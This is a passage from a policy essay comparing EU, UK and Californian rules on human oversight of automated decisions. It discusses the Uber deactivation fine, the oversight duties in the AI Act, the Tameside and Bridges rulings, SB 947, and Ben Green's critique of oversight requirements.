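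In August 2026 the Dutch data-protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for fully automated driver deactivations between 2018 and 2022 and for telling drivers too little about them, according to EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The regulator's deputy chair said these decisions "should first have been reviewed by a human", according to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026). Uber has appealed and, according to Hennis, says people are involved in these decisions today.

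In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice also held that people can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles that an organisation actually applied to their data, and that handing over a complex formula isn't enough. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 so that a contract could justify an automated decision even where a person could have made it. White reported in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* in October 2026 that member states had only just agreed their negotiating position on the wider package, so the existing text still applies.

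The EU's AI Act gives more detail on how oversight should work. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can understand their limits, disregard or reverse their output, and stop them. It also requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, which it describes as a tendency towards "automatically relying or over-relying" on the output. This is a weak remedy, because knowing about the bias doesn't show anyone which recommendation is wrong. Article 26 requires deployers to give oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority" and to support them. Deployers must also monitor the system and keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Six months of logs would be far too little to repair something like Robodebt, which reached back about five years.

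These duties don't yet apply to high-risk systems. They were due in August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. By October only one standard was out. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, credit and public benefits, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, which include many medical devices, according to European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, complains that the EU has only given itself more time, though her main objection to the Act is that it demands too much.

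### What British law requires

The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* gives people rights over solely automated decisions through Article 22C of the UK GDPR, which has been in force since 5 February 2026. But Huq (2026) points out in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* that these rights don't cover decisions with meaningful human involvement, even if AI strongly influenced them.

Huq argues that an older duty to gather relevant information fills part of this gap. In the 1970s an education secretary ordered Tameside council to go ahead with abolishing its grammar schools, because he thought the council wouldn't manage to select pupils in time after teachers threatened not to cooperate. The House of Lords ruled against him. Lord Diplock, one of the judges, considered whether the minister had asked the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it.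 The minister had never established whether the council could select pupils well enough without the teachers' help.

Huq thinks an official who relies heavily on an AI recommendation needs to examine whether the system is suitable and reliable, as well as the facts of the case. The law firm Browne Jacobson warns local authorities that they may struggle to defend a decision if they can't explain where its key inputs came from.

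The duty may not demand much in practice. Courts mostly let the authority decide how far to inquire, and intervene only if no reasonable authority could have been satisfied with what it knew. A department with a mediocre report from its vendor might pass that test. Huq notes that the legal scholar Paul Craig doubts the test is strict enough for AI. Huq thinks it can adapt, because information about a system becomes more important the more an official depends on it.

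A 2020 ruling about another duty supports Huq's general point. In *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police*, the Court of Appeal found that the police had breached their equality duty because they had never satisfied themselves that their face-recognition software was free of unacceptable racial or sex bias. The judges understood why the manufacturer had kept its training data confidential, but said this didn't relieve the police of their own duty to check.

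### What California will require

California's governor signed SB 947 on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If they rely primarily on one, a person must corroborate the decision. If that person can't, the employer may not use the system's output for that decision. The employer must give the employee written notice, and the employee can ask for a description of the data about them that the system used.

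The law allows the reviewer to corroborate a decision with the same data that produced it. SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026) rightly objects to this. If a warehouse scanner breaks and the system records a worker as idle for 40 minutes, a reviewer who checks the scanner log will find the same 40 idle minutes. An earlier version of the law would have required the reviewer to carry out "an independent investigation", according to an analysis by the California Legislature. That would have been much more likely to reveal the broken scanner.

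Enforcement also got weaker. The successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that earlier versions would have let workers sue, but under the final law only the Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can act. The penalty is $500 per violation, less than many employers would spend on a careful investigation. But once someone shows that an employer used a system for such a decision, the employer has to prove that it didn't primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules. In the Horizon cases, the burden fell on the subpostmasters. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill because of compliance costs and possible penalties, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026).

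Deployers complain, with some justification, that they can't fix a system somebody else built. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), by the British parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, finds that powerful developers have too much freedom to pass liability on to deployers, who are often less able to identify risks. It calls for responsibility to rest with whoever can best prevent the harm. When the harm comes from a badly chosen proxy, that is usually the developer. But if a welfare office's reviewers have 84 seconds per file, only the office can give them more time.

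### Green's criticism of oversight rules

Ben Green (2022) argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that rules like these may make matters worse. He examined 41 policies that call for human oversight and concluded that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require. He argues that the policies legitimise systems that governments might otherwise have had to abandon, because a flawed algorithm seems acceptable once an official has to approve its output. They also shift blame from the agencies and developers who chose the system to the front-line staff who use it.

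Green proposes that before agencies adopt an algorithm, they justify using one for the decision at all and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review that justification. Agencies would therefore have to consider at the start the option of not deploying an algorithm, which rules about human reviewers tend to overlook.

Much of the evidence on automation bias supports his first claim. The second is harder to test because nobody can observe which systems governments would have dropped without a human reviewer to point to. Departments do point to one, as DWP did when it defended its fraud model, but a government under pressure to save money might have used the same model with no reviewers.

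There is also a good case for keeping oversight rules. Without Article 22, the Dutch regulator would have had a much weaker basis for fining Uber, and drivers would have had a weaker right to reach a person who could reinstate them. That person doesn't need to be good at spotting hidden errors, because the driver can tell them what went wrong. Some oversight also works well before a decision takes effect, as arbitration in breast screening shows.

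Green's objection is strongest against rules that a deployer can satisfy just by assigning someone to review decisions. Neither SB 947 nor the oversight duties in Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act require a deployer to measure how many errors its reviewers catch. Legislators could add that requirement without removing anyone's right to reach a person. A deployer whose reviewers caught 30 percent of planted errors would then find it hard to argue that they made its system safe.
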